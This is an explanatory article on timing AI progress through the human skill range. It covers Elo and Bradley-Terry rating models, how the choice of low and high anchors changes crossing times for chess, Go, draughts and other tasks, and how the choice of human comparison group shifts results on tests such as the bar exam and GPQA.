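# Rating systems and human baselines for timing AI progress through the human skill range

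## What does it mean to time AI across the human skill range?

In several activities, AI systems began at or below the level of a human beginner and later overtook the best human players. People who study the pace of AI progress want to know how long that took. The human skill range for an activity runs from a stated low level of human performance, such as a novice's, to a stated high one, such as the world champion's. The crossing time is the calendar time AI takes to go from the low level to the high one.

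AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a crossing time of about 49 years. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, counts from 1957, when a program played at about 800 on the Elo scale (the rating scale chess players use, explained below), to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers. The highest rating any human had reached by then was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Counting from 1957 to 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match, gives 40 years. Counting to 2006 from around 1950, where another chart puts a machine above 1000, gives 56 years. The 1957 and 1950 figures both come from charts that don't give their sources.

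The subtraction is correct in all three cases. A crossing time is just

crossing time = date AI reaches the upper anchor − date AI reaches the lower anchor

where an anchor is a human level fixed on a scale so that machines can be placed against it. The trouble is in what someone has to settle before subtracting. They need a scale: the 2006 date rests on a rating, the 1997 date on the result of one match, and AI Impacts points out that winning the match does not show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. They need a comparison group, meaning the people whose results serve as the human baseline. They need the two anchors. And they need test conditions, such as how long each side may think. The rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, count a game involving anyone at 2400 or higher only if each player has at least two hours for 60 moves, so a top player's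 FIDE rating measures slow chess and nothing else. A program's strength depends on its thinking time too, and on the computer it runs on.

Forecasters use the time AI took to cross the human range in past tasks to guess how long future crossings will take. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, argued that if AI usually moves through the human range slowly in narrow skills, then general AI will probably also take some time to get from the least demanding paid work to the level of an AI researcher. Grace allowed that general AI might differ from game programs, for instance if better algorithms drive it more than faster hardware does. The more recent *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) forecasts how fast AI will improve once it automates AI research. One of its parameters is the rate at which AIs get better at "research taste", the ability to choose research directions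 and to select and learn from experiments. The forecasters estimated that rate from historical data on how quickly AIs moved through the human range on various metrics, so any error in those crossing times affects the parameter.

### The Elo model

Much of the evidence comes from games, where skill is usually measured by Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. An expected score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws, and the Elo model does not distinguish between them.

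Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, observed that players have good days and bad days. He assumed that a player's performances follow a bell-shaped normal curve around an average, and he set 200 rating points equal to one standard deviation. In his model, the player who performs better on the day wins. Because both players vary, the difference between their performances has a larger standard deviation, about 283 points (200 times the square root of 2). A 200-point lead is therefore about 0.71 standard deviations, which corresponds to an expected score of 76% under the normal curve.

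Most modern descriptions replace the normal curve with a logistic one, which has almost the same shape and is easier to calculate. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score is

Ea = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Suppose A is rated 1800 and B is rated 1600. Then (1600 − 1800)/400 is −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316. A's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76, and B's is about 0.24. Because the formula divides the rating difference by 400, every 400 points of advantage multiply the odds by ten. FIDE uses a printed table based on Elo's normal curve, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the logistic formula as a close approximation to it.

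| Rating lead | Odds under the formula | Expected score, formula | Expected score, FIDE table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 92% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 100% |

Both curves are assumptions about how people play, and real games may not follow them. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, reports that an earlier analysis of 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014 found results that differed from FIDE's table. So 76% is the model's prediction for a player with a 200-point lead, and the player's actual average score may differ.

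The formula turns ratings into predictions. A second rule turns results back into ratings:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The K factor, K, is the most points that one game can move a rating. If K is 20 and B, the weaker of the same two players, wins, B scores 1 against an expected 0.24. B gains 20 × 0.76 = 15.2 points and rises to 1615.2, while A loses the same amount and falls to 1784.8. B would have gained 5.2 points from a draw and dropped 4.8 after a loss. If the 200-point gap is accurate and there are no draws, B wins 24% of the time and loses 76%, so the gains and losses cancel on average (0.24 × 15.2 = 0.76 × 4.8). If B is really stronger than 1600, the gains outweigh the losses and B's rating climbs until they balance.

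The theory does not determine K. Elo gave a working range of 10 to 32. FIDE now uses 40 for newcomers and most juniors, 20 for other players who have not yet reached 2400, and 10 for those who have. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers ratings for AI models, explains that a large K makes a rating respond quickly to real changes in skill but also to luck, while a small K makes it steady but slow to change. By FIDE's older estimate, when K is 10, new results largely replace old ones in a rating after about 75 games. If a program improves quickly and its operators carry one rating forward from version to version, the published rating will lag behind the program's real strength, and the program will appear to pass an anchor later than it did.

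### The Bradley-Terry model

The Elo system updates ratings as games come in. Its static counterpart is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player one fixed strength for the whole set of games. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, trace it to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry and, before that, to work by Zermelo in 1929 that the two did not know about. Each player has a positive strength b, and the probability that A beats B is

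bA / (bA + bB)

If b is set to 10^(R/400), this becomes the Elo formula, but the two methods fit ratings differently. An analyst using Bradley-Terry takes all the results together and finds the strengths that make them most probable (maximum likelihood). An Elo update adjusts two players' ratings after a single game, so the order of the games affects the final ratings. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor, 2024) explains that the two are closely related because each Elo update is a small step of fixed size in the direction that makes the latest result more probable under Bradley-Terry.

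The static version arguably suits machines better than people. A given release of a program stays equally strong from its first game to its last if it runs on the same computer and doesn't learn between games, whereas a human player may improve a good deal over the same period.

Maximum likelihood can't give a finite strength to a program that has won all its games, because whatever number the analyst tries, a higher one fits better. Jerdee and Newman note that the estimates exist only if a chain of wins leads from every player to every other, and no chain leads to an undefeated program. FIDE's rating system has the same problem with perfect scores. In its regulations, FIDE calls the rating difference "necessarily indeterminate" and enters 800 points as a notional figure. Jerdee and Newman get a finite answer by assuming in advance that extreme strengths are unlikely, so the answer depends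 partly on that assumption.

### Why ratings from different pools do not compare

A rating pool is the set of players whose results against one another determine a list of ratings. Within a pool, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other, and games between them can test that prediction. If A is rated 1800 and B 1600, A's expected score against B is 76%. Adding 300 to every rating in the pool would raise them to 2100 and 1900 but leave A's expected score at 76%. Because the predictions depend only on rating differences, no set of game results could show which of the two lists is right.

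Elo wrote, "It is only differences on the scale that have real significance." Chess already had a tradition of using 2000 to mark a strong club player, and he kept it because players accepted it. He also wanted enough "ballast" in the numbers that nobody's rating would go negative. Another federation, website or computer list can start its numbers somewhere else, so players rated 2000 on different lists may differ considerably in strength. Only games between players from the two pools can show how far apart the lists are.

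The 49-year figure for chess depends on combining two rating lists in this way. Rybka's 2902 comes from the Swedish computer list and Kasparov's 2851 from FIDE's list of human players. A 51-point lead would mean an expected score of about 57% in a single pool, but it means that here only if games between people and programs have aligned the two lists properly. If the alignment is off by 100 points, the end date would move by a little over two years at the average pace of machine progress, which was about 43 points a year from 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006. The bottom of the range has a similar problem. FIDE currently publishes no ratings below 1400, so the beginner's rating of 800 has to come from another pool.

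Even within one pool, nobody measures the full range directly. Under the formula, a player rated 800 would score about one point against a player rated 2851 in every 134,000 games. The gap between them is instead the sum of many smaller gaps, each estimated from games between players of more similar strength, so a persistent error in the smaller gaps adds up across the range.

### Percentiles and raw scores

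Many skills have no head-to-head games, or have contests in which hundreds of people work on the same problems. Performance in these skills is commonly measured by percentile, the share of a stated comparison group that a performer beats. If a contest has 1,000 entrants and a program's result would place it above 800 of them, the program is at the 80th percentile. The percentile depends on the group as well as the program. Without the 500 weakest entrants, the same result would beat 300 of 500, which is the 60th percentile. A percentile also doesn't show whether the next person up is slightly better or far better, so equal steps in percentile can represent very unequal steps in skill. An Elo difference at least estimates the size of the gap.

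A raw score is simpler than a rating or percentile because it is just the points earned or the proportion of tasks solved. It needs no opponents, and two systems that take the same test years apart can be compared directly. But a score of 60% doesn't correspond to a human level until people have taken the test too, and the effective floor and ceiling often differ from 0% and 100%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options per question, where guessing earns 25%, a score of 70% becomes 60%, since it covers 45 of the 75 points above chance. Epoch AI also adjusts the top of the scale when a test has known errors. The first version of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, had an error rate of 43% across its first three tiers, so about 57% on those tiers counts as full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*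 (2025) notes that most AI tests also saturate within years or even months of their introduction, leaving little room to measure further progress. It addresses this with a fitted ability scale, a statistical model that places AI systems and tests on one line even when different systems took different tests.

### The usual anchors

Four human levels often serve as anchors, whatever the scale. A novice knows the rules but has little practice. The median competitor is the middle performer among entrants to a stated competition, and is usually much better than the median member of the public, since most people never enter. An expert has passed a threshold set by a profession or federation, such as a title. The champion is the best person at a given date. This anchor is the easiest to identify, but it is based on the fewest people.

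None of the four is defined by a number. Elo's categories for chess put novices below 1200, candidate masters and experts from 2000 to 2200, and world championship contenders above 2600. AI Impacts sets its beginner at 800. Slides on chess ratings from the University at Buffalo put a "true beginner" at 600, followed by a question mark.

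## Where does the human range start and end?

No agreed number marks a novice or a champion, so anyone timing AI's progress through the human range has to decide where that range starts and ends. Each end has several reasonable definitions, and AI may meet them many years apart.

### Candidates for the low end

The lowest candidate for the start of the human range is random legal play. A program can reach this level by picking any legal move, so the date it was reached is just when somebody first wrote a program that could play a complete game. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* gives 1951 for chess, when Alan Turing published such a program, worked out on paper. Hardly any human player moves at random, so this level is really below the human range.

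A novice usually means someone who has just learned the rules, and AI Impacts starts the human range for chess there. It uses a rating of 800, taken from a Wikipedia article that gave this figure for a "non-scholastic" beginner, apparently leaving out school-age players. The same article put the average player at 1500 and professional level at 2200.

A casual adult who never enters tournaments would represent the public better, but such people rarely have ratings, so it is hard to say when programs passed them. Median competitors have ratings, but a program that has caught up with them has already covered a good part of the range. If we take 1500 as the median competitor's rating, measuring from there leaves out 700 of the 2,051 points between the beginner at 800 and Kasparov at 2851.

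Some tasks have no reference points for the lower end of the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers have tested some programs only against experts, which makes it difficult to compare those programs with beginners or average people.

### Candidates for the high end

A program can beat a champion without being the stronger player. Suppose a program is 200 points weaker than the world champion and no games end in draws. The Elo formula gives the program a 24% chance of winning any one game. Over six games, it has an 81% chance of winning at least once but only a 3% chance of winning four or more. If one win over a champion counts as crossing the top of the human range, a clearly weaker program can do it by playing a few games. Winning a match is better evidence, though a weaker program will occasionally do that too.

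Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997. According to the Internet Chess Club (2025), no reigning world champion had lost a match to a computer before. AI Impacts' history of chess programs gives 1997 as the year chess AI became superhuman, but its work on crossing times dates the first program rated higher than any human to 2006.

If ratings on the computer and human lists are comparable, a program rated above every human would score more than half the points against the best human player over many games, though it could still lose some of them.

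The strictest candidate for the end of the human range is a program that never loses to any human. No program can play everyone, so in practice confirming this takes a proof. A team led by computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer gave one for English draughts (also called checkers) in 2007, showing how either side can guarantee at least a draw from the starting position. *Checkmate for checkers* (Geller, 2007) reported that the team's program was unbeatable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* points out that programs could still improve at beating opponents who make mistakes.

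### The crossing time for chess

AI Impacts took its starting point of 800 in 1957 from a chart in roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Robot* (1999). The point probably represents the Bernstein program, which the Chess Programming Wiki dates to around 1957 and describes as the first complete chess program. If so, the first complete chess program already played at a beginner's level.

The rival chart, which starts the crossing in about 1950, comes from a 2002 article by L. Stephen Coles. That date is hard to believe if Turing's paper program of 1951 was the first that could play a full game. The chart also marks "now" at around 1993, so its later part must be a projection. AI Impacts preferred Moravec partly because he seemed more reliable. It also wanted any error to make the human range look narrow, and a later start shortens the crossing.

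The 2006 end date holds whether the human record is Kasparov's peak or the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, because Rybka's 2902 on the Swedish list exceeded both. Carlsen's rating was still the human record when AI Impacts published its estimate in 2020. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, which uses the same list, puts Shredder 9 above human level a year earlier, in 2005.

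The table below shows how the crossing time changes with the anchors. The dates for an average player and a master are rough, because they assume steady progress from a rating of 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006.

| Starting level | Date reached | Years to the 1997 match win | Years to the 2006 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1000 (Coles) | about 1950 | 47 | 56 |
| Beginner, 800 (Moravec) | 1957 | 40 | 49 |
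| Average or club player, 1500 | about 1973 | 24 | 33 |
| Master, 2200 | about 1990 | 7 | 16 |

The longest crossing in the table is eight times the shortest, although the history of computer chess is the same in every row.

The Swedish list is a partial check on the estimated dates. It begins in 1984 with the Novag Super Constellation at 1631, more than 300 points below what steady progress from 1957 would predict. A straight line from that machine to Rybka reaches master level, 2200, in about 1994, which would be only 12 years before Rybka's 2006 rating. But the list covers programs on ordinary computers, and special machines could be far stronger. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov nine years before Rybka's rating. So the strongest machine of any kind may well have reached master level several years before 1990.

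Deep Blue is also hard to rate. *A closer look at chess scalings* plots it at 2900, a figure chosen "a bit arbitrarily" based on Deep Blue's narrow win over a player rated 2860.

A dating error matters more when AI crosses the human range quickly. If the start date is wrong by four years, a 49-year crossing time changes by about 8%, but a 7-year crossing time changes by more than half.

### What "before 1987" means for Go

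Go beginners start at 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu as they improve. Stronger players count up through the amateur dan ranks, and professionals have their own dan ranks, up to at least 9. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), AI reached beginner level some time before 1987 and superhuman level in 2017.

The start date is vague because early Go programs did not play in human tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace relied on informed guesses, including some by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program. These guesses suggest that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. The end date is the year Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Grace accepted that three games did not prove that AlphaGo was the stronger player, and supported the date with a later version's results against the one that beat Ke.

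If programs passed the beginner level at an unknown time before 1987, AI took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go. Grace gives only this minimum. The first Go program dates from 1968, so the crossing took at most 49 years. AI Impacts gives 49 years for chess, so AI may have crossed the range in Go in about the same time or almost two decades faster.

Recording "more than 30 years" as 30 years would bias any average speed upward. If the true figure is 49 years, the calculated speed would be about 63% too high. Recording an end date of "before" a given year as that year would bias the average downward, because the date gives only a maximum duration.

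### Anchors of other kinds

For English draughts, AI Impacts compared programs directly with people rather than using a rating scale. It estimated that programs reached beginner level in about 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated one on television. It did not know how well that program played. Part of its evidence was a report that IBM's share price rose fifteen points after shareholders saw the program.

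The crossing ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before Tinsley withdrew because of cancer. Chinook officially won the match, but six draws suggest that the two were about equally strong. AI Impacts' figure of 38 years is therefore the time it took to roughly match the champion. Counting to the 2007 proof instead gives 51 years.

*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives about 21 years for the video game, from 1998 to 2018, though those dates are 20 years apart. The start date comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, who thought anyone could have written a program to beat a new player as soon as the game came out. The end date is the year AlphaStar, another Google DeepMind system, beat the professional player MaNa 5–0.

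MaNa seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship standings, so AlphaStar had beaten a strong professional but not the champion. Korzekwa calls this "high professional" in the text but "superhuman" in the table of dates. The following year, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, AlphaStar placed in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players in Europe, so more than a hundred people could have ranked above it. The two anchors also come from different games, because the 1998 date is for the original StarCraft and AlphaStar played its sequel.

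For image recognition, the human range runs from an untrained person to a trained one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses ImageNet, a large collection of images sorted into categories. A person or program gets five guesses at each image's category and is right if any of them matches. Five untrained people, a few of them friends of the researchers, got between 74% and 89% of images right, with a median of 81%. The top of the range is an annotator who had studied many of the categories and got 5.1% of images wrong.

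AlexNet, a neural network, passed the untrained median in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%. A later network passed the trained annotator in 2015 with about 4.5%, so crossing the range between them took three years. But AlexNet had not matched the best of the five untrained people, who made errors on 11% of images. Counting from that person's level would shorten the crossing. The best program in 2010 was still behind all five people, so counting from the weakest of them could lengthen it.

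The top of this range is also uncertain. Few people practice ImageNet classification, so AI Impacts could not say how well a talented and highly trained person would do. The three years are the time AI took to get from the level of ordinary human vision to that of the better of two trained annotators, and the range includes no equivalent of a world champion.

Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with ophthalmologists, but not with novices, at detecting an eye disease from photographs. It reports sensitivity, the share of diseased cases caught, and specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared. The doctors averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity, measured against the pooled judgment of several experts.

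A 1996 program had 88.4% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity, so it caught more disease than the average doctor but raised more false alarms. In 2016, a Google program reached 97.5% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity, which Johnson judged on par with the eight ophthalmologists in Google's comparison. Johnson says the move from just below expert level to slightly above it took about ten years, although the two programs are twenty years apart.

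A program that performs at expert level on one set of images may not do so on another. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of seven programs on 311,604 images from US veterans. The programs' sensitivities ranged from about 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders.

### Thresholds set by percentile

Another approach is to define the anchors as percentiles before looking at any particular skill. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) does this. It applies the same levels to narrow systems with a single skill and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most tasks at least as well as a human.

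| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
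| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaZero, Stockfish |

Skilled adults are those who have the skill in question, so for English writing the group includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. A 2025 revision of the paper renamed Level 4, previously called "Virtuoso".

Deep Blue and AlphaGo each beat the top human player in a match, yet Morris and colleagues place both below Level 5, the superhuman level, though they describe their placements as approximate. The step from Level 4, which starts at the 99th percentile, to Level 5 can be very large. If 100,000 people have a skill, about 1,000 are above the 99th percentile, and a system may need years to get from the weakest of those to the strongest. The comparison group also changes between Levels 1 and 2, from unskilled people to skilled ones.

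The percentiles are hard to apply without test results from a suitable group. Morris and colleagues put the image generator DALL-E 2 at Level 3 because its pictures are better than most people can draw. That is a much looser standard than the 90th percentile of adults who have learned to draw.

A later Google DeepMind proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), changes the comparison group to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It suggests testing these adults and calculating the share that an AI system outperforms in each of ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning. In a specialized skill such as chess, the median of such a sample would be far below that of skilled adults, so "50th percentile" means a different level in each paper.

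Burnell and colleagues use the median and the 99th percentile as markers. They write that outscoring the best person in the sample would be a somewhat stronger test, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The top score depends on whether one exceptional person happened to take part and tends to rise as the sample grows, while the median is much steadier.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses only one anchor, a "well-educated adult", and scores systems from 0% to 100% of the way to AGI. That is enough to date when AI reaches that level, but measuring how long AI takes to cross the human range requires two anchors, one at each end.

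### A narrow range or a wide one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has argued that everyone from the "village idiot" to Einstein occupies a small part of the scale of possible intelligence. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* sets out the argument that human brains are nearly identical compared with those of other animals, so taking AI from a mediocre human level to an excellent one may also take little engineering work. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) raises a related puzzle: the gap between a mouse and an average person seems far larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. On this view, the decades AI took to cross the human range in board games are exceptional.

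AI Impacts favors the view that the human range is wide. In one year of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored 0 and someone scored 100. A 1957 study of research laboratories found that the top scientists were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. These comparisons leave out everyone who never entered the field, so the range across all people is presumably wider. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* similarly suggests that, in many skills, the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world.

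But large differences between people are only weak evidence of how hard it is to build a better AI, as AI Impacts accepts. Harmful mutations would produce such differences however hard it was. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to build or would be easy to improve.

A chess champion differs from a beginner in both talent and years of practice, which further complicates the comparison. A reader commenting on Grace's 2015 essay argued that most of the gap could come from practice, in which case we could learn little from chess about the range of general intelligence. The commenter preferred to compare people with equal training, such as those with none. That narrower range would be sensible for forecasting general ability, but it would exclude champions.

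A narrow range is also the right choice for estimating how soon AI will surpass the best professionals after matching ordinary ones. In chess, that range starts at master level, and AI took 7 or 16 years to cross it, as shown in the table above. Estimating how long AI will be between the worst and best human players requires the wide range, which took 40 or 49 years to cross.

Crossing times for the champion range are easy to confuse with those for the full human range. In recorded performance on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AI took two or three years to get from the lower end of champion level to beyond the best human player. AI Impacts guessed that the distance from beginner to champion level was at least four times as great, and that the full crossing would therefore take at least a decade.

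## Which people count as the human baseline?

An anchor such as "expert" or "median competitor" stands for a particular group of people. The level measured for that group depends on who takes part, which results researchers keep, and the conditions participants work under, including their time, practice, pay and permitted tools. Any of these can raise or lower the human level, which changes the date at which AI appears to reach it.

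### Who takes part

Suppose 100,000 people practice a skill and the best 1,000 of them enter a contest. An AI system that beats 900 of the entrants is at the 90th percentile of the contest. But it is also better than the 99,000 people who didn't enter, so it beats 99,900 of the 100,000 practitioners and is at their 99.9th percentile. In general, if the best share s of practitioners enters and the system beats a share p of the entrants, then

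share of practitioners beaten = (1 − s) + s × p

With s = 0.01 and p = 0.9, this is 0.99 + 0.009 = 0.999.

The formula assumes that the worst entrant is better than every practitioner who didn't enter. If the entrants were a random sample of practitioners, the two percentiles would be about the same. Most real contests, including those on the programming site Codeforces, are probably between these two cases.

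In the example, where the entrants are the top 1% of practitioners, a system that rises from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the contest moves only from the 99.1st to the 99.9th percentile of practitioners. The contest percentiles therefore overstate how much of the human range it has crossed. The contest also can't show when AI passed the median practitioner, because a system that loses to every entrant could be anywhere in the bottom 99%.

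In March 2023, OpenAI announced that its language model GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the comparison was with people who took the Illinois bar exam in February 2019. Eric Martínez, then a PhD candidate at MIT, objected that most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and that repeat takers tend to score lower. He compared the same reported score with different test takers.

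| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | about 69th |
| July takers | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | about 45th to 48th | about 15th |

The last drop comes from leaving out the takers who failed. If 30 of every 100 first-time takers fail, a program that beats 62 of the 100 beats only 32 of the 70 who passed, which is about the 46th percentile. The bottom two rows are rougher because Martínez had no full list of first-timers' scores and assumed they followed a bell curve.

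Martínez told the New York State Bar Association that first-time takers seemed the most accurate comparison group, or only those who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. VnExpress reported that the researchers behind the original estimate rejected his conclusion. By his figures, AI had outscored the median first-time taker by March 2023 but had not quite reached the median of those who passed.

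Another approach is to estimate how the whole world population would do. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, gave language models a known group's results on a test question, described the group, and asked for the world population's results. To check the method, they had the models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. On a set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for simply reusing the subgroup's results. On TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The predictions there also tracked the full sample less closely than the subgroups' unadjusted results did, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse. Even the better result only tests the method within a single sample,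 and estimating results for the whole world is a much larger step.

### Whose results count

METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, rates software tasks by how long people take to complete them. For one large set of tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it had about 460 human attempts and used 286 successful ones. The others failed, had problems such as the use of banned AI tools, or involved tasks outside the study.

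METR left out the failures because some people lacked the expertise for a task and others seemed to get bored or interrupted. Its pay scheme also gave people a reason to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. But counting only the successes makes tasks look shorter than they are, since people who would have needed much longer may never have finished. On the longer tasks, people often succeeded less than half the time. METR therefore has less confidence in its ratings of those tasks and thinks it may be underestimating how fast AI is improving.

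The choice of baseline can shift a date by more than a year. METR measures an AI system's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that the system completes half the time. It also calculated a horizon for its human testers, this time counting their failures. METR had paid them to spend up to 8 hours on a task, so it expected a horizon of about 8 hours, but the result was about 1.5 hours. If AI horizons double every seven months, as METR had found at the time, AI would reach the 8-hour level about 17 months after the 1.5-hour level. METR considers the lower figure artificially low because so many of the failures seem to have come from the pay scheme.

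Researchers can also use only the best human result as the baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, used 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. If an AI system and two experts were equally good, and luck decided who did best on each task, the system would beat each expert half the time but both only a third of the time. A system that had already caught up with the typical expert would therefore still appear to be behind this baseline.

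### The conditions people work under

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much test conditions affect human scores on questions about images. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they read the question either before the image or only after it. People who saw the image briefly and then read the question got 66.9% right, while those who read the question first and had unlimited time got 81.0%. Of 20 AI models given the same questions, 13 beat the first group but only six beat the second.

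The gap from published baselines can be even larger. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published human score is about 99%. The best score in any of Kang and colleagues' four conditions was 60.6%, even though they had cut the choices to two, so guessing would earn 50%. A model scoring 80% would be far worse than people by the first figure but far better by the second. The comparison is approximate because Kang and colleagues used only 96 of the questions. They also suspect that some details were too small for anyone to see on a screen of fixed size.

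Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and AI the same instructions, response format and access to tools. That makes the comparison more even, but identical conditions can still put one side at a disadvantage. For example, people who can't zoom in on a large image may miss something that a model can read from the full file.

Conditions affect the AI's score too. When Martínez simply asked GPT-4 to answer the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, it scored at about the 70th percentile of July takers. A tailored prompt that included sample answers raised its score to the 95th. He also questioned the essay scores, because the researchers who marked GPT-4's essays compared them with examples of good answers, while trained graders with detailed guidelines mark the real exam.

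### Two expert scores on one science test

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts to be hard to answer even with a search engine. AI developers commonly report scores on its hardest 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which has collected human scores on many AI tests, lists three for this one:

- 81.2% for the original study's experts, who had or were working toward PhDs in the relevant field
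- 69.7% for a second group of PhD-level experts, recruited by OpenAI
- 21.9% for skilled non-experts, who had or were working toward PhDs in other fields.

The non-experts did worse than the 25% expected from random guessing because of how the test's designers chose the questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the designers favored questions that experts had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. On the full set of 448 questions, the experts scored 65% and the non-experts 34%, so the selection raised the experts' score and lowered the non-experts' score.

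OpenAI's experts had no part in that choice, so their 69.7% doesn't have the same bias. The bias may explain some of the 11.5-point gap between the two expert groups, and differences in skill, effort or conditions may explain the rest.

The date at which AI "passed experts" depends on which expert score is used. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on September 12, 2024, gives scores of 50.6% for GPT-4o, 73.3% for o1-preview and 77.3% for o1. OpenAI announced that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on the test, which is true if experts score 69.7%. Neither version of o1 reached the higher expert score of 81.2%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question, instead of a single answer, raised the best score only to 78.3%.

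Later models passed the second, higher figure. Epoch AI lists developers' own scores of 86.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.5% for xAI's Grok 4 and 85.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5, and its independent tests gave similar results. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so AI passed the second figure at most 11 months after o1 passed the first. Epoch AI's scores have a standard error of around 2 to 3 points, which adds some uncertainty to both dates. By 2026, AI was ahead on either baseline, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 96.3% in independent tests by Artificial Analysis.

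The non-expert score can't supply a start date for the crossing. A program that picked answers at random would already have beaten 21.9%.

### How well studies describe their human baselines

In a 2025 paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines in AI evaluations. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's summary, they concluded that existing baselines were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support robust comparisons between people and AI. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, list some of the faults: samples that were small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, different sets of questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

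In the Policy Lab's own collection, two of the human scores for MATH, a mathematics test, come from one person each. A computer science PhD student scored 40%, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Timing AI's progress from 40% to 90% would therefore measure the time AI took to get from one person's score to the other's. For MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the expert score of 89.8% is the test designers' estimate.

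Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced tests made up of questions about images. About 51% included no human evaluation, and another 28% gave a human score but not the number of people tested. Only one report gave a time limit for the human participants. Kang and colleagues point out that nobody can reconstruct the conditions from the reports, although the missing details don't show that the original studies were careless.

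Wei and colleagues also produced a checklist for designing and reporting human baselines, which the Policy Lab recommends as a standard for recording who the participants were. A separate reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), covers tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. It asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports with the standard and found that many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of them.

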